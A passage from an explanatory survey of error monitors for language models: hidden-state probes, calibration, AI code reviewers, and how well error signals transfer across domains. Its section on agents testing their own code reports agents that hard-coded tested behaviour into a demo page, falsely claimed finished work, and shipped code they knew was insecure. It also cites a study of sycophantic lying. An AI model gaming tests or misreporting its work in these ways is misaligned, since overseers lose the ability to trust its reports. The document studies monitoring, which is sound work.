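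4. They compared the faulty and repaired versions. A token counts as wrong if the repair changed it or inserted something just before it, and a line counts as wrong if it contains a wrong token.

In one case, GPT-4o had to write a program that rotates the digits of a number, or reverses them if the shift is greater than the number of digits. Its only mistake was one token, ">=" instead of ">", so the program works for most shifts but fails when the shift equals the number of digits.

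The labels leave out many of the hardest failures. The researchers dropped 407 of GPT-4o's 953 failed programs because they had neither a working repair nor a known solution for them.

The probe reads hidden states from the middle layer of a Qwen coding model with either 0.5 or 7 billion parameters. It reduces each token's hidden state to 32 numbers. To score a line, it takes the largest value at each of the 32 positions across the line's tokens. With only two positions, for example, tokens at (0.2, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.1) would combine to (0.7, 0.9). A logistic regression then turns these 32 maximums into a probability. The same probe can score a token, a line or a whole program, because the maximum can be taken over any number of tokens.

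Gros and Devanbu report calibration as a Brier skill score, which compares the monitor's Brier score B with that of a monitor that always gives the base rate p:

skill = 1 − B / (p(1 − p))

A perfect monitor has a skill of 1, one that always predicts the base rate has a skill of 0, and one that does worse than the base rate has a skill below 0. In the five-answer example from the first section, the monitor had a Brier score of 0.166 against 0.24 for the base rate, so its skill is 0.31. They also tried Platt scaling, which uses labelled examples to fit a slope and an offset that adjust the probabilities. The table gives the results for lines of code written by GPT-4o.

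| Monitor | AUROC | Skill before scaling | Skill after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Agreement with five more samples | 0.72 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o's stated confidence in each line | 0.75 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Probe on the 0.5B model | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Probe on the 7B model | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The code-trained probes ranked lines only slightly better than GPT-4o's stated confidence did, and their main advantage was calibration. All three generic signals were worse than always predicting the base rate until the researchers rescaled them. Rescaling requires some labelled code, but much less than training a probe.

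In that test, the probes trained and were tested on the same mixture of four problem sets. When Gros and Devanbu held out one set at a time, the probe on the 0.5B model did worse than resampling on all four. These are the AUROCs for lines by GPT-4o:

| Held-out problem set | Probe (0.5B) | Five more samples | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| MBPP+ | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
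| LiveCodeBench | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| RepoCod | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

RepoCod is the most realistic set, since its problems come from popular GitHub projects. The probe's skill there was 0.08 after scaling, compared with 0.19 for resampling. Training on code gave the probe little advantage on unfamiliar kinds of code. The results for Qwen's programs were more mixed, although resampling again did best on RepoCod.

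Gros and Devanbu then tested the 0.5B probe on 1,200 answers from HaluBench, a collection of sound and hallucinated answers in ordinary language. The probe, trained only on GPT-4o's code, reached an AUROC of 0.72, but its probabilities were overconfident. Refitting the probability scale on HaluBench raised its skill to only 0.07. Probes that read later layers transferred less well.

That 0.07 is close to the probe's 0.08 on RepoCod, so moving from code to prose may have reduced the probe's performance only slightly more than moving from programming puzzles to real projects did. The comparison is rough because the HaluBench score is for whole answers and the RepoCod score is for single lines. In either case, an operator could use the probe to decide which answers to check first, but shouldn't treat its probabilities as error rates.

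*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026), a later study of probes on code, reports an AUROC of up to 0.90 for whole programs on LiveCodeBench, with weaker results on real software projects. Finding the faulty line was much harder, but when the probe ranked the lines of a program already known to be wrong, the fault was among its top three 81% of the time in the best setting. Klassert suggests screening whole programs first and ranking lines only in the risky ones.

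### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was an early attempt to train a language model to review code. It was a version of GPT-4 that read a question and an answer and commented on specific passages. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write the kind the contractors preferred.

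CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On ChatGPT's naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred critiques written by models to those written by people 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did, but reviewers who worked with it reported fewer than it did alone.

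McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers.

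This is evidence that a monitor trained on code can find errors elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much that training helped. CriticGPT started from a general model, and it was compared with unaided people, not with a model that lacked the training. The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a persuasive critique may have lowered some ratings by itself.

### Newer code reviewers

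CriticGPT reviewed short programs in isolation. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor at OpenAI, which can search a project's whole codebase and run code. Giving GPT-5 these abilities helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved it further. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a project) a day.

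Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want it to comment only when this value is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and that the trust lost to a false alarm is as bad as losing another 10 minutes. If fixing the bug now saves an hour, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. If the fix saves only 10 minutes, the chance must be above 75%. A reviewer therefore needs a lower threshold for serious bugs.

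Developers changed their code after 53% of comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These rates only roughly indicate precision, because developers can act on bad comments or ignore good ones.

The best recent evidence on recall comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* by Yang, He and colleagues (2026). They collected 1,000 bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects, then gave reviewing agents the pull requests that contained them. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. The study doesn't measure false alarms.

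Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change went in and missed the other half. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs they had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, the reviewers and Opus 5 would have caught 82.1% of the bugs.

Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further bugs from a large company's private code. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowledge of the rest of the project or evidence from running the code, but the agents mostly read and searched. Even Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps.

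Like the best checkers in medicine and law, these agents use general-purpose models, and the drop in performance on private code suggests that they lack knowledge of the particular project. Yang and colleagues recommend giving the agents this knowledge and building a test set from the organisation's own past bugs. Planted bugs are a poor substitute for real ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models and reported an F1 of 0.847 on synthetic examples and 0.066 on real pull requests.

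### Agents that test their own code

Coding agents now write a program, test it and decide when it is finished, so the same model may produce both the answer and the evidence that it is right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' judgement of their finished work with the results of hidden tests on 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated each fix's chance of success. It could read the code but not the test results.

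| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Telling the second agent to look for bugs instead of judging correctness reduced the overconfidence. The ordinary reviewer gave one plausible one-line fix, which turned out to fail, an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix 25%. For Gemini and Claude, this instruction also raised the AUROC, to 0.57 and 0.64, although with only 100 tasks the gains could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered every estimate by about the same amount, and simple rescaling gave better calibration.

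Tests that agents write themselves can miss a lot. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library, a package of code that other programs can call. In the six runs without access to the researchers' 222 tests, the agents wrote their own tests and declared the work complete, but their libraries failed 33 to 74 of the researchers' tests.

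Giving the agents the tests caused a different problem. Eleven of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of them the agent had put at least some of the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration page, and the matching part of the library was unused or missing. One run scored 221 with no library, yet the agent reported that it had done the job. Ma and colleagues exposed the unused code by disabling it and rerunning the tests, which gave the same score. One task with two agents can't establish how common this behaviour is, but *AgentSWE* (2026) also describes agents that fit the visible cases and claim to have finished work when their own records contradict them.

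Security is a further difficulty. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that agents tend to stop once the functional tests pass. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), the agent recognised the risk in 90 of 434 runs that produced a vulnerability, but delivered the insecure code anyway. A monitor that read the agent's working notes might have caught some of those cases, even if every test passed.

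A separate reviewer helps, but it may share the writer's blind spots if both use the same model. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer recovered fewer known bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and that the gap widened when the reviewer had less compute. The two sets of bugs may differ in difficulty, so shared blind spots are only one possible explanation. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

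## Whether an error signal learned in one domain works in another

Labelled errors are cheap to collect for code and trivia but expensive for medicine and law. An operator would therefore like to train a probe on code or trivia and use it in medicine or law. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer if the probe gets no labelled examples from the new domain.

Transfer between domains is a problem only for monitors that are trained. Semantic entropy and a model's stated confidence require no such training, although their accuracy also varies between domains.

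### Early doubts about a universal signal

By 2024, some researchers had argued that language models represent truth in a universal way, which would let a single probe detect errors on any task. Orgad and colleagues tested this on ten datasets, ranging from trivia to the sentiment of film reviews, with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Their probes read the hidden state at a different word from most earlier probes. In the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", they read it at "Hartford" instead of at the end. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics.

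They then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, as expected if the signal were universal. However, the transferred probes rarely did better than a baseline that needs no training, the lowest score the model gave to any token in the key part of its answer. Much of the apparent transfer could therefore come from the model giving low scores to words it is unsure of, which it may do in any subject.

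An operator would probably get worse results than these, for two reasons. The researchers used labelled answers from the target dataset to choose which layer and word position to probe. They also counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, because a probe that ranks answers backwards has still found a signal. That makes sense in a study of what models represent, but an operator without labels wouldn't know to reverse the ranking.

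The probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as from one set of factual questions to another, or from one common-sense task to another. Transfer between trivia and mathematics worked better in one direction than in the other, which Orgad and colleagues could not explain. They concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of truth and advised caution in using trained detectors on new tasks.

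### Comparing the directions of probes

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric reason for these failures. A linear probe scores a hidden state by its position along one direction, so two probes can be compared by the angle between their directions. The usual measure is the cosine of that angle:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

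Here a and b are the two probes' lists of weights. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, so the probes would rank most answers alike. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0, so the directions are orthogonal (at right angles). Suppose in a new domain the correct answers lie at (4, −3) and the wrong ones at (−4, 3). The first probe scores both 0 and can't separate them, while the second separates them perfectly.

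Azizian and colleagues trained probes on seven datasets with three models of up to 8 billion parameters. Three datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) contain general factual questions, and the others cover reading comprehension (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and mathematical word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). Probes transferred among the three factual sets, but those for biology and mathematics were isolated from the rest.

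On Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.5. The directions for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, had a cosine above 0.7. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, so cosine accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer.

"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these results. Orthogonal directions are 90 degrees apart, while a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. Two probes with a cosine of 0.3 would therefore be much more similar than two random directions, even if they weren't similar enough for useful transfer.

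The researchers also trained probes that use only a few of the 3,584 numbers. For most pairs of tasks, the probes shared fewer than 15% of the numbers they used. This is weaker evidence of separate signals than it seems, because the information is redundant. In the medical study by Vankadaru and colleagues, 500 randomly selected neurons detected errors almost as well as the best selection, so two probes could use different neurons and still respond to the same signal.

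Training on several other tasks did not solve the problem. A probe trained on six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Azizian and colleagues also tried a more elaborate detector, which chose between 16 small networks, but it did no better than the simple probe. They also used labels from the target task to find the best weighted sum of the other six probes, and this still did worse than a probe trained on the target task. However, one probe trained on all seven datasets came close to the specialised probes, so a single probe can apparently cover several tasks if it has labels from each.

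### Six domains and five models

Azizian and colleagues included no legal questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on a wider range of subjects. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict its errors on trivia, and they asked whether the same neurons would predict errors in other subjects.

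For each question, they scored every neuron by multiplying its activation by the length of its outgoing weights, which reflects how strongly the neuron affects the rest of the model. For each domain, they then trained a classifier that keeps only a small set of neurons and predicts whether the model's answer is wrong. They tested each classifier on all six domains.

| Domain | Task | Form of answer |
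|---|---|---|
| General | trivia questions | free text |
| Legal | find the holding that fits a passage | one of five options |
| Financial | judge the sentiment of a sentence about finance | one of three categories |
| Science | school science questions | one of four options |
| Moral | judge whether an action is wrong | one of two categories |
| Code | judge whether code contains a vulnerability | one of two categories |

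In the transfer matrix below, each row is the classifier's training domain and each column is the domain of the test questions. Each entry is an AUROC averaged over the five models.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General** | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| **Legal** | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
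| **Financial** | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| **Science** | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| **Moral** | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| **Code** | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The bold diagonal shows how well each classifier does on new questions from its own domain. Each column compares the classifiers an operator could use in that domain. A law firm, for example, would get 0.796 from the legal classifier and 0.722 from the science one, but only 0.582 from the one trained on general knowledge.

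The diagonal averages 0.783 and the other 30 cells average 0.563. Vaddi and Vaddi describe this as a loss of about 28% of the classifier's discriminative power, but guessing would score 0.5, so the average margin over guessing falls from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of 78%.

The general-knowledge classifiers transferred best on average, as the trivia probes did in the tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, but they averaged only 0.59 on the other domains. The code domain lowers the overall figures because its classifiers barely worked even on code. Without the code domain, the average for transfer is 0.59, so the main result holds. These weak results are little evidence about code-trained monitors in general, since the probe Gros and Devanbu trained to find faulty code reached 0.72 on ordinary prose.

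Averaging over models also hides large disagreements. The legal classifier averages 0.552 on moral questions, which looks like near-guessing on every model. The individual results are very different:

| Model | AUROC, trained on legal and tested on moral |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-Mini-4B | 0.779 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.604 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.374 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.256 |

An AUROC of 0.256 means the classifier usually gives right answers higher risk scores than wrong ones. The study's lowest figure is 0.210, for Nemotron's code classifier on moral questions. A monitor like this is worse than none, because it would mostly send right answers for checking and let wrong ones through.

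Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that some neurons predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another. A simpler explanation is that the classifier partly detects which answer the model is giving. If one model's moral errors mostly come from calling harmless actions wrong, and another's from calling harmful actions acceptable, a classifier that responds to the answer "wrong" would predict the first model's errors well and the second model's badly.

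### What else differed between the domains

Vaddi and Vaddi attribute the failures to differences in knowledge and reasoning, but their domains also differ in the form of the task. The general domain requires a written answer, and the financial one tests sentiment more than knowledge of finance. Any of these differences could cause a failure to transfer from trivia to finance.

The same problem affects their explanation of the best results, which were between law and science. On Mistral-7B, the legal classifier scored 0.873 on science and the science classifier scored 0.845 on law, close to the scores of classifiers trained on those domains. Vaddi and Vaddi propose that both subjects need structured logical reasoning. But these are also the only two domains in which the model picks from four or five written options, so the classifiers may have learned to recognize a doubtful choice between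 options. A shared format isn't always enough, since classifiers hardly transferred between the moral and code tasks, which both have two possible answers, though the code classifiers had learned little that could transfer.

Many cells are based on few questions, with test sets ranging from 264 questions down to 26 for Llama's moral judgements. On those 26, the general-knowledge classifier scored 0.876 and the moral one 0.805, a difference that is probably due to chance. The paper also gives a second estimate for the diagonal, and some cells differ a lot between the two. Llama's financial classifier, for example, scores 0.890 in the matrix and 0.662 in the second estimate. The average over all 30 diagonal cells barely changes, from 0.783 to 0.793, so the overall gap is more reliable than any single cell.

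The training sets were also small. Each classifier selected from hundreds of thousands of neurons using at most 1,000 questions, so it could easily pick up accidental features of a dataset. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained the classifiers with different random seeds, on average only 47% of the neurons selected in at least one of two runs were selected in both. Asking a model to think step by step also changed the selection, raising the number of selected neurons from 71 to 171 for Phi-3.5-mini on trivia. Since the selected neurons change this much within a domain, finding different neurons in different domains isn't good evidence that each domain has its own error mechanism.

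All the models in these three studies have at most 8 billion parameters. Vaddi and Vaddi found no clear trend with size within the narrow range they tested, and they note that much larger models may have more general signals. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 did transfer to medical answers, but those probes also had larger and more varied training data.

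### Recognising the task instead of the error

A detector can get a good AUROC on mixed data without evaluating any answer. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* demonstrates this with RAGTruth, a dataset of model answers in which people have marked the hallucinations. It mixes three tasks: answering questions from documents, summarising news, and writing descriptions of businesses from structured data (data-to-text).

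Llama-2-7B made far more errors on data-to-text than on the other tasks. The published results imply the following counts for the test set:

| Task | Answers | With hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 150 | 123 |
| Question answering | 150 | 52 |
| Summarising | 150 | 51 |

The researchers wrote a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 bad answers, or 54%, and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 good ones, or 12%. For a monitor that only says yes or no, with ties counted as half, the AUROC is:

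AUROC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2

This gives (1 + 0.54 − 0.12) / 2, or 0.71. Four published results for trained or tuned detectors on the same data range from 0.70 to 0.75.

The best of them, ReDeEP, is based on how the model uses the supplied documents and how much it relies on its own knowledge. Its token-level version scored 0.73 on the whole dataset, but only 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. Most of its overall score therefore came from the difference between tasks. A detector that reads hidden states can easily use this difference, since a simple probe identified the data-to-text task perfectly. The prompts for that task contain JSON, which is full of brackets and labels.

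This shortcut stops working when a detector is used on another task. A linear probe trained on one of the three tasks scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on the others. But with the same settings it scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on its own task, so its score had little room to fall. Most of the detectors' scores also fell close to chance when they were moved from RAGTruth to SQuAD, where another language model had labelled the errors by comparing answers with a reference. ReDeEP doesn't learn from labels in the usual way, but its settings need tuning. On a third dataset, Dolly, it scored 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with those chosen for RAGTruth.

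The same test applies to medicine. Vankadaru and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86 for probes on four combined medical datasets with very different error rates. The medical model Meditron was wrong on 74% of the exam questions in MedQA but only 5% of PubMedQA's automatically generated questions about biomedical research papers. A rule could ignore the answers and use each dataset's error rate as the risk score. The table compares this rule's AUROC, calculated from the published counts, with the probe's.

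| Model | Rule that knows only the dataset | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.86 |

For the first two models, recognising where a question came from would give results almost as good as the headline figures. The probe on Llama-3.1 must have detected something besides the question's source.

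### Changing one thing at a time

In most transfer experiments, the subject, format, writing style and source of the wrong answers all change together. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate them within medicine. They took 500 questions from MedQA, each with its correct answer and one wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles. One question about heart failure, for example, has these versions:

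- **Textbook:** "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?"
- **Patient:** "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it?"
- **Clinical note:** "Most common etiology R-sided HF?"
- **Colloquial:** "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol"

The researchers showed each question and answer to four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and asked whether the answer was medically correct. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of this prompt, using 400 textbook-style questions, and tested it on the other 100 in every style. To test transfer across specialties, they trained on seven fields of medicine and tested on eight others. They also tested the original probe on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and on the medical parts of MMLU, a broad academic benchmark.

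| What changed | Average AUROC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.775 | |
| Specialty | 0.753 | 0.03 |
| Style: patient | 0.728 | 0.05 |
| Style: colloquial | 0.696 | 0.08 |
| Style: clinical note | 0.631 | 0.14 |
| Dataset: MMLU-medical | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Dataset: MedMCQA | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The specialty test has its own baseline AUROC of 0.784. Changes of style lowered AUROC by 0.095 on average, so a new dataset reduced it more than a new style did, and a new specialty reduced it very little. Some specialties were still harder than others, with average AUROCs from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology, which has a more distinctive vocabulary.

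The comparison between style and dataset is less clear than it looks in the table. For each style, Mishra and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on that style's test questions, which an operator without labels can't do. For new datasets, they kept the layer chosen on MedQA. When they chose one layer using textbook questions alone, the average loss from style rose from 0.095 to 0.160, which is more than the loss on MMLU-medical but less than the loss on MedMCQA. Hospital notes could therefore be a serious problem for a probe trained on textbook prose.

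Training the probe on all four styles recovered 0.061 on the three unfamiliar ones. Asking the model directly whether the answer was correct worked as well as the probe on the two larger models, and its performance dropped less when the style changed. Orgad and colleagues also found that a trained probe often has no advantage over a simpler signal outside the conditions it was trained on.

Mishra and colleagues then looked for the cause of the large drop in performance on MedMCQA. Its questions are short, such as "Concentric teeth bite mark on forearm, what to do next?", while those in MedQA describe a patient at length. They had Claude expand 100 of the short questions into MedQA-style cases without changing the answers. The probe's AUROC was 0.559 on the expanded questions and 0.561 on the originals, so the form of the question made almost no difference. Within MMLU-medical, the probe did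 better on short questions about clinical knowledge (0.72) than on the long cases that most resemble MedQA (0.65).

They conclude that the most likely cause is how the exam writers wrote the wrong options, but another of their results points to the wording of the answers. When Claude rewrote the answers as well as the questions, the probe's AUROC on MedMCQA rose to 0.727. The rewrite was meant to keep the medical facts and the wrong options the same, so the difficulty of those options can't explain most of the loss.

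The probe may have learned a difference in how Claude writes right and wrong answers, possibly length, since Claude tended to make the right answers longer. A rule that only counted words scored between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten questions, but 0.52 on the original MedMCQA.

However, the probe had learned more than length. Mishra and colleagues also tested it on 84 questions from the public on Reddit that verified doctors had answered. Claude extracted a correct claim from each doctor's reply and changed a few words to make it false, so the probe could not use length to tell the two versions apart. The probe scored 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.68 on Llama-3-8B, but only 0.61 and 0.54 on the two smaller models.

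The probe also had trouble with negation. In one case, it gave almost no chance of being right to the correct answer, which was that the drug bromocriptine was "not likely to be the causative agent". Earlier critics of truth probes had reported the same weakness. This matters a great deal in medicine because many correct statements are about what a patient doesn't have or shouldn't take.

### Transfer between medical datasets

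Vankadaru and colleagues also trained a detector on each of their four medical datasets and tested each detector on all four. These detectors predict errors in the model's own answers, whereas the probe in the previous experiment judged answers that the researchers supplied. Two of the datasets, MedMCQA and MedQA, contain exam questions. The other two are parts of PubMedQA, one labeled by experts and the other by a computer program. BioMistral and Meditron are medical models, and Llama-3.1 is a general one.

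| Model and training data | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, automatic | PubMedQA, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BioMistral-7B** | | | | |
| MedMCQA | **0.722** | 0.614 | 0.632 | 0.491 |
| MedQA | 0.647 | **0.661** | 0.774 | 0.551 |
| PubMedQA, automatic | 0.499 | 0.474 | **0.954** | 0.737 |
| PubMedQA, expert | 0.539 | 0.494 | 0.764 | **0.868** |
| **Meditron-7B** | | | | |
| MedMCQA | **0.612** | 0.511 | 0.696 | 0.502 |
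| MedQA | 0.530 | **0.582** | 0.496 | 0.502 |
| PubMedQA, automatic | 0.515 | 0.508 | **0.939** | 0.732 |
| PubMedQA, expert | 0.506 | 0.491 | 0.819 | **0.852** |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | |
| MedMCQA | **0.859** | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.630 |
| MedQA | 0.821 | **0.785** | 0.695 | 0.608 |
| PubMedQA, automatic | 0.585 | 0.593 | **0.974** | 0.709 |
| PubMedQA, expert | 0.555 | 0.543 | 0.903 | **0.834** |

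On the two medical models, detectors trained on PubMedQA performed close to chance on exam questions, even though both datasets are about medicine. Detectors transferred much better between the two parts of PubMedQA. A "medical" error monitor built this way could therefore fail when a hospital uses it on a different kind of medical question.

Meditron's detectors were weak on exam questions even when trained on the same exam, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.58. They had little signal to carry over, so their results are better evidence about how well Meditron's errors on these questions can be detected than about transfer. PMC-LLaMA's detectors were similar. The very high scores on automatic PubMedQA should also be treated with caution because errors there are rare, with Llama-3.1 making only 89 errors in 4,992 answers.

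Llama-3.1's detectors transferred well between MedQA and MedMCQA, although the probes of Mishra and colleagues failed on the same pair of datasets. On MedQA, the detector trained on MedMCQA scored 0.762, against 0.785 for the one trained on MedQA. On MedMCQA, the detector trained on MedQA scored 0.821, against 0.859 for the one trained on MedMCQA. BioMistral's detectors lost somewhat more in transfer, 0.05 and 0.08.

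Several differences between the studies could explain this. Vankadaru and colleagues had about 5,000 questions from one exam and 10,000 from the other, compared with 400 for Mishra and colleagues. The detectors in the Vankadaru study also read the hidden state at the start of the model's own answer, where the wording of a supplied answer couldn't mislead them. A detector trained on one of these exams can sometimes work on the other.

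### Subject or dataset construction

The evidence points more to dataset construction than to subject matter as the cause of failed transfer. Switching between medical datasets loses anywhere from almost none of the signal to all of it, while switching specialties within one dataset produces a loss of about 0.03. The trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fit this pattern, since they transferred to other short factual questions.

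But a change from cardiology to neurology is much smaller than a change from medicine to law. To measure the effect of a large change of subject, researchers would need to keep everything else the same, for example by training on the medical questions in a broad exam benchmark and testing on its legal ones. None of these six studies does this. The closest evidence is the transfer between law and science in the matrix, where the two tasks share a format. The scores there are about 0.7, which is well above the average for transfer but 0.07 to 0.10 below the scores of classifiers trained on the target domain, so the change of subject may also have an effect.

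Exam questions are also only a stand-in for real use. A clinical assistant writes long answers from messy notes, and its mistakes may look nothing like the wrong options in an exam. How well a monitor suits a hospital therefore depends on how closely its training data matches the hospital's own documents, questions and typical errors. A probe trained on general long answers could be a better starting point than one trained on medical multiple choice. The results of Obeso and colleagues on medical conversations support this, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of probe directly.

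## Whether broader training or a few local labels close the gap

A probe can fail on a new dataset even if the model has a common error signal, because the probe may have learned accidents of its training data instead. People who hold the middle position think this signal exists and that developers can detect it by training the monitor on many kinds of data, or by fitting it to some labelled answers from the deployment setting. Varied training data would suit operators better, because one developer could do the labelling for all of them.

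### The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's hidden states contain many directions that separate true from false. Some work in every domain, some in a few related domains and some in only one. A probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of these directions, and it transfers to a new domain only to the extent that the mixture includes directions that also work there. If the hypothesis is right, one study can find good transfer and another almost none in the same model.

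Most of the testing used Llama-3.3-70B. Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated most of the true and false statements, which cover definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within fiction. A fifth set, about ethical behaviour, came from an existing dataset. Probes trained on any one of the five types worked well on the other four.

They also tested two unusual kinds of lying. In the sycophantic set, the model first answered a science or mathematics question on its own, then saw it again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a different answer. Its second reply counted as a lie if it switched to agree with the user. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie. Probes trained on the five ordinary types had AUROCs of about 0.55 on both sets. A probe trained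 on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types, much worse than guessing.

A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them, including both kinds of lying. But its training data included labelled examples from every domain it was tested on. The result shows that a common direction exists, but leaves open whether a builder could find it without labels from the new domain, which is what an operator needs to know.

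Ying and colleagues also separated the directions shared across domains from those specific to one. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction they removed had an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00 in every domain. After removing the shared directions, they could still find directions that worked in one domain but were close to chance in the rest.

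A model's training can affect how well probes transfer between domains. Probes trained on four of the ordinary types had an AUROC on sycophantic lying of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B, which had only learned to predict text, and 0.62 in the chat version. A probe that transfers well on one version of a model may therefore do worse after the developer retrains the model.

These experiments use statements that the model may internally represent as false. But when the model makes an honest mistake, it may have no internal sign that it is wrong. The study also included no legal documents, clinical notes or computer code, and Ying and colleagues warn that even broad training cannot guarantee coverage.

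### A better measure of similarity between probes

Azizian and colleagues found only a moderate link between transfer and the cosine of the angle between two probes. Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure. Llama-70B's hidden states have 8,192 dimensions, but most of the variation in their data lies along fewer than 100. Two probes can differ greatly along dimensions where the data hardly vary and still rank answers almost identically.

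Their alternative, the Mahalanobis cosine, gives more weight to the dimensions that vary most:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

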